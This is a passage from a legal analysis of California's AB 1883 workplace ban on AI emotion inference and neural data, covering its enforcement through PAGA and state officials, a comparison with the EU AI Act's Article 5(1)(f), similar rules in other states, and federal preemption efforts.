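Business groups had argued that private suits would punish honest errors. Their coalition wrote that "any misstep in interpreting or implementing" the bill could lead to a lawsuit against a business of any size. The argument was strongest against the May version, which had more and vaguer prohibitions. It still has some force, because lawyers disagree about the safety clause and about whose emotions the ban covers. An employer that misread the bill could have had to pay its employees' legal fees as well as damages.

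However, a right that only officials can enforce depends on whether they have the time and interest. In its letter, the business coalition also complained that enforcement by the Commissioner would require more staff and cost the state money. Private suits would have shifted some of that work to workers and their lawyers.

The deleted right to sue may have been weaker than either side suggested. A worker could have sued only for damages "caused by the violation." An agent who saw their low empathy score but kept the same job and pay would have had little to claim apart from distress. An agent fired because of the score would have had a much better case.

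### The leftover words about "an employee"

The Senate removed the right to sue but left a sentence that seems to rely on it. Section 1582(d)(2) states that "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor" may recover either a statutory penalty, which goes to the employee, or a civil penalty, but not both for the same violation.

This sentence probably does not let the Stockton agents sue directly. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that workers can sue under a Labor Code section only if the Legislature clearly intended it. Here the Legislature removed a different sentence that expressly allowed such suits.

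Section 210 of the Labor Code, on late wages, helps explain AB 1883's wording because it also makes employees choose between a statutory penalty and a civil one. Under section 210, employees claim the statutory penalty at a section 98 hearing, and they can pursue the civil penalty under the Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA). AB 1883 no longer mentions section 98 hearings, so employees appear unable to use them, but they may still be able to use PAGA.

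**What PAGA allows**

PAGA, passed in 2003, lets an employee sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties that a state labor agency could have collected. The employee can also seek penalties for violations against coworkers, but since 2024 must personally have suffered the violations alleged. The state keeps 65 percent of the penalties and employees share 35 percent. If the Stockton company paid $150,000 in penalties, the agents would receive $52,500, or $175 each.

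The case for using PAGA to enforce AB 1883 is fairly strong. PAGA applies to "any provision of this code" with a civil penalty that the state's labor agency or its divisions can collect, which includes section 1582. AB 1883 does not exclude PAGA suits. In *Wood v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (2023), the appeals court let an employee use PAGA to enforce the paid sick leave law, even though that law also relies on the Commissioner and gives workers no direct right to sue.

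The argument that workers cannot bring PAGA suits rests on the August amendment, since it would be odd for the Legislature to remove lawsuits by workers while leaving them another way to sue. But the deleted sentence let workers recover their own damages, while a PAGA suit enforces the state's claim for penalties. The Senate Appropriations analysis also describes PAGA in its background section, so the staff handling the amendment knew about it, yet they did not write that the change would block such suits.

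The Stockton agents can therefore probably use PAGA, although no court has ruled on the question. An agent would first have to notify the company and the state labor agency. The employer generally then has 33 days to fix the violation and avoid the suit, unless the Labor Code section is on a list in PAGA. AB 1883 did not add its sections to that list, so the company might escape a PAGA case by promptly switching off the software and making the agents whole. It is unclear what making them whole would require for an agent whose only injury is a score.

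Public employees have a weaker case for seeking PAGA penalties, because the California Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Alameda Health System* (2024) that public employers are not subject to them. A county worker could argue that AB 1883 is different because it expressly names counties, but would probably have to rely on officials to enforce the law.

### Can the state enforce it?

Assembly Appropriations staff estimated in April that enforcement could cost the Commissioner's office millions of dollars. They noted that the office mainly handles wages, hours and retaliation, and that the bill was "generally outside the usual scope" of its work. To investigate the Stockton company, the Commissioner's staff would need to understand what a voice model infers, which is different from checking a payroll.

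In August the Senate Appropriations Committee put the cost at $2.6 million in the first year and $2.5 million a year afterwards. The bill provided no money. The estimate came before the Senate changed "shall" to "may," so the office could legally do much less than staff assumed. To bring in $2.5 million a year, the office would have to collect 5,000 full penalties, or about 17 cases the size of Stockton's if each agent counted once.

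The expected cost to the state as an employer fell as the bill narrowed. In April, staff expected it to exceed $150,000, partly because agencies such as the prison department might have to replace equipment. By August, the estimate was "likely minor, if any." Few state agencies are likely to need software that reads emotions or brain signals.

The Commissioner's office already has more work than it can handle. The California State Auditor reported in May 2024 that about 47,000 wage claims were waiting at the end of June 2023, more than double the number five years earlier. Decisions often took two years or longer, although state law allows at most 135 days. The backlog may have changed since then, and the figures cover individual wage claims, which are handled by different staff than citations. Still, an office this far behind on unpaid wages has good reason to give emotion scores a lower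 priority.

State prosecutors might not enforce the bill. In April, when the bill had many more prohibitions, the Attorney General's Department of Justice told Assembly staff that it was unlikely to bring cases. District and city attorneys might be interested in doing so, especially if a large local employer were involved.

Prosecutors' authority under section 1582 is also temporary. It depends on a part of the Labor Code that lasts only until January 1, 2029, according to the Assembly and Senate labor committees' analyses. Unless the Legislature extends it, prosecutors will have two years to enforce AB 1883 this way.

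The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys could still sue private companies under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers almost any unlawful business practice and carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each agent counted as one violation, the Stockton company could face up to $750,000 under that law, five times the maximum under AB 1883.

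## How the law compares with the European Union's ban and other US rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work in all 27 member states since February 2, 2025. From January 2027, a company with staff in both the EU and California will have to follow both this ban and California's. Both cover a call center that labels its agents' voices as angry, but they differ on typed messages, brain signals and software vendors.

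### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act forbids selling, supplying or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes that the European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban.

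The European Commission explained how it understands the ban in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines quote the act's reasons for the ban, which are that emotion recognition is unreliable and can lead to discrimination, and that workers have little power to object to it. They also cite Barrett's 2019 review of facial expressions. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

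**Biometric data**

The guidelines limit the ban to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. These include faces, voices, posture, gait, heartbeats, brain waves and typing rhythm. The meaning of written words is not biometric data, so the Commission considers AI that judges the mood of a text to be outside the ban.

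The Commission took this limit from the act's definition of an "emotion recognition system." Article 5(1)(f), which sets out the ban, contains neither the limit nor that term, but the Commission argued that the act's rules on emotion recognition should have a similar scope. A court could disagree and apply the ban to text as well.

A court could also narrow the ban by counting data as biometric only if it can identify a person. EU data protection law sets this condition, and the AI Act's definition leaves it out. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that recital 14 of the act says to interpret "biometric data" in light of data protection law. An employer could then argue that software measuring the stress in a voice is legal if the measurements could not identify the speaker.

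**Emotions, fatigue and pain**

The act states that pain and fatigue are physical states, not emotions, and gives systems that detect tired pilots and drivers as an example. The guidelines also distinguish detecting behavior from inferring emotion. Software may count how often a news presenter smiles, but it may not infer that an employee is happy. It may also detect a raised voice, unless it uses this to infer anger.

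An employer cannot avoid the EU ban by calling an emotion an "attitude." That would make it harder in Europe than in California to argue that software scoring an agent's empathy by tone of voice measures a skill rather than an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum raises the unresolved question of whether the ban covers a product with a different main purpose, such as a meeting transcriber that can also infer emotions. The same question arises in California when an AI call summary adds a remark about the agent's mood.

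**Call centers**

The guidelines use call centers as an example three times:

- A call center may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions.
- It may use emotion recognition to train an employee, but only if human resources staff never see the results and they have no effect on the person's job.
- It may track customers' emotions, for instance to help staff cope with angry callers.

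AB 1883 has no exception for training. It is also less clear about customers, because it refers to "an individual's" emotional state.

**Medical and safety reasons**

The Commission reads this exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. The employer must have an explicit need, must check whether a less intrusive method would work, and may not use the data for anything else. Monitoring staff for stress, burnout or depression does not qualify. An employer may measure anxiety or loss of concentration that creates a specific danger, for example in someone operating a dangerous machine, but may not use the results to judge that person's performance.

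The guidelines also cover security systems that pick up employees by accident. A stadium may use AI to recognize aggressive behavior in a crowd even though the system will sometimes infer the emotions of the stadium's own security guards. The stadium has to try to avoid screening the guards and make sure the results do not harm them. This rule would help the hospital that uses microphones to listen for aggressive patients. In California, the hospital's legal position depends on how courts read the safety clause.

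### Vendors, fines and enforcement

AB 1883 applies only to employers. The European ban also applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it covers providers wherever they are based. A California vendor can therefore break EU law by selling in Germany a product that it can legally sell to an employer in Fresno, even though that employer is not allowed to use it.

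The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Article 99 in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, so a company with 100 employees and a turnover of €20 million could owe at most €1.4 million.

The 300-agent call center in Stockton would be too large for the lower limit on fines, because the EU's definition of a medium-sized company stops at 249 employees. In Europe it could be fined up to €35 million, more than 200 times the most likely maximum of $150,000 under AB 1883. A July 2026 amendment created a category for slightly larger companies, and the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* suggests that they also get the lower limit. But under the amended article, the lower limit applies to these companies only for lesser violations, not for breaking the bans in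 Article 5.

National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. Each country decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies, while AB 1883 sets the same $500 maximum for public and private employers.

No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(f) yet, possibly because the system is still new. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the act, mentions delays in setting up national governance. The closest case is from 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank under data protection law. The bank had used AI to analyze emotions in recorded calls, and the authority ordered it to stop. The authority said that employees needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position.

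The July 2026 amendment did not change the workplace ban. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and those that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since December 2. The amendment also postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as employment from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. These duties will cover emotion recognition that the workplace ban permits, such as reading customers' voices.

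### The two laws side by side

The European column follows the Commission's guidelines, which a court could reject.

| Question | AB 1883 | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Employees | Employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants |
| What data can the emotion ban cover? | Any data that a surveillance tool collects | Biometric data only |
| Does it cover mood analysis of text? | Yes | No |
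| Does it ban collecting neural data? | Yes, if the tool uses AI | No, but it bans inferring emotions from brain waves |
| Is fatigue an emotion? | Probably not | No |
| Is there a safety exception? | Yes, but its scope is disputed | Yes, if strictly necessary to protect life or health |
| Does it bind vendors? | No | Yes |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $500 per violation | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover |
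| Who enforces it? | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and probably employees suing for state penalties | National authorities |

The European ban does not cover a headband that reads a truck driver's brain waves only to detect tiredness, because tiredness is not an emotion. European data protection law still applies, since brain recordings can reveal information about a person's health. In California, the same headband arguably breaks the ban on neural data.

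### Software that reads frustration in typed messages

Suppose a software company has customer support teams in Sacramento and Dublin. It wants to use an AI model to scan the teams' chat messages and show managers which employees seem frustrated.

From January 1, 2027, a company in Sacramento may not monitor its support staff for frustration, for the same reasons that a county may not scan its staff's email for signs of it. The company could try to rely on the safety clause, but finding frustrated support staff has little to do with safety.

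The ban does not apply in Dublin, because the model uses no biometric data. The company still has to follow data protection law, which requires a valid legal basis for analyzing the messages. Employees' consent is rarely enough, because they may not feel free to refuse. If the company uses the model to evaluate its staff, the AI Act will probably treat it as a high-risk system. From December 2027, the company would then have to tell employees about the system and assign a trained person to oversee it.

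Small changes to the product would alter these results. If the model also measured how hard or fast people type, the European ban would apply too. If the company used this new version only on independent contractors, it would be illegal in Dublin but legal under AB 1883. If the model flagged only messages that customers had marked as unhelpful, it would be legal under both laws, because it would no longer infer anyone's emotions.

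California is therefore stricter on text, which matters more as employers use language models to read messages and transcripts. The AI Act lets member states pass laws that protect workers better, so Ireland could ban this software.

### The closest rules in other states

Other states mostly require employers to give notice or get consent and do not forbid emotion recognition itself.

**Illinois**

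The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get a written release before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, or scans of hand or face geometry. Employers can make signing the release a condition of employment, so a worker who objects may have to find another job.

The Illinois act covers an emotion tool only if the tool collects one of these identifiers. Software that maps a face to judge its expression may do so. In *Deyerler v. HireVue* (2024), a federal judge let job applicants pursue a claim over video interviews that analyzed their faces. Software that measures only pitch and pauses might not create a voiceprint, and software that reads messages collects no biometric identifier.

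Illinois gives workers a much stronger remedy than California. They can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving any other harm. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. If the Stockton company were in Illinois and negligently collected 300 agents' voiceprints without a release, it could owe them $300,000. The agents would receive this money, whereas the state keeps most of the penalties in a California PAGA case.

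**Colorado, Connecticut and Montana**

Colorado added neural data to its consumer privacy act in 2024, a few months before California did the same. Connecticut's later law, which took effect in July 2026, covers only data from the central nervous system. The Colorado and Connecticut acts both exclude people acting as employees from their definition of a consumer, so a Colorado mining company can require brain-wave headbands without breaking the neural-data rule. Montana's 2025 law added neural data to an act on consumers' genetic privacy. The law's definition of nonneural information could help California courts.

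Colorado protects employees' biometric identifiers under a separate amendment that took effect in July 2025. Employers may require workers to consent to collection for only a few purposes, such as safety, opening secure areas, and recording the start and end of the workday. This rule resembles the limit on facial recognition that the California Legislature removed from AB 1883.

**New York**

Since May 2022, private employers in New York that monitor phone calls, email or internet use have had to give new employees written notice, get them to acknowledge it, and display the notice where everyone can see it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws.

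An employer in New York could use the software that detects frustration in messages as long as it gave this notice, which does not have to mention emotions. AB 1883 bans the software but requires no notice of other monitoring, so a New York worker is more likely than a California worker to know that someone is reading their email.

### Is it the first law of its kind?

In a press release on the day Newsom signed AB 1883, the California Federation of Labor Unions called it and three other laws "first-in-the-nation bills." In the same release, Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts labor federation, said California was the first state "to finally pass meaningful legislation on AI in the workplace."

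No state law before AB 1883 appears to have banned employers in general from using AI to infer their employees' emotions or collect their neural data. Legislators elsewhere had proposed such bans. For example, a 2023 Massachusetts bill called An Act Preventing a Dystopian Work Environment would have banned workplace monitoring that used emotion recognition, but it did not pass.

Two earlier US laws have similar restrictions. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states," but that law protects clients, not staff. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, including voice stress analyzers, on employees and applicants. Most private employers were therefore barred from using voice analysis to judge whether workers were lying nearly four decades before AB 1883.

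Lynch's broader claim is hard to defend. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and has required them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. People may disagree about whether that law is "meaningful", but it does regulate AI in the workplace. The European Union's ban also came before AB 1883.

### The federal challenge to state AI laws

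President Trump's administration wants a single national policy on AI in place of different state laws. Its main step so far is an executive order of December 11, 2025, in which Trump told federal agencies to act against state AI laws that conflict with that policy:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous.
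- States with onerous laws were to lose access to part of a $42 billion federal program for broadband internet, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.
- Two independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, were to look for ways in which federal rules could override state ones.

The order does not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but a president's instructions to agencies cannot do so without a statute or valid regulation behind them. States can also challenge the funding conditions, because Congress controls federal spending and grant conditions must be clear when a state accepts the money.

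The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (October 2026) described the court fight over that law as the test case. The law covers AI used in employment decisions, among others, so a ruling on it could show which arguments might work against California. The administration does not appear to have sued over AB 1883.

**Bills in Congress**

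Congress could override state laws directly, which is called preemption, but it has not agreed on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released an AI draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

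Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of leading AI companies. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. As of late October, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They expect differences between state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. Trump can veto any bill, so a standard would probably need support from both parties.

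**The arguments**

The administration argues that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups, and that they could weaken American companies competing with China. It also objects that a large state can in effect set rules for the whole country. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

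The administration's argument about cost has some force against AB 1883, since a national employer may have to switch off a feature only for its California staff. But employers already follow different state rules on wages, breaks and sick leave, and turning off emotion scores is simpler than complying with many of those rules.

### How exposed is AB 1883?

AB 1883 is in little immediate danger of being struck down. It regulates how employers treat employees in California, an area that states have traditionally had the power to control. Because it treats companies from other states the same as Californian ones, it is hard to challenge under the constitutional rule against burdening interstate commerce, particularly since the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). An employer or vendor might instead argue that the First Amendment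 protects an AI system's conclusions as speech. A court could answer that the law regulates surveillance of employees and leaves vendors free to make and sell the software.

The June draft would probably not have affected AB 1883 either. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as blocking state laws "related to AI development," and AB 1883 places no duties on developers. A broader bill that also blocked state rules on the use of AI could suspend AB 1883 for private employers. The law's rules for public employers might survive, because Trump's order asked for a national law that would let states decide how their own governments use AI.
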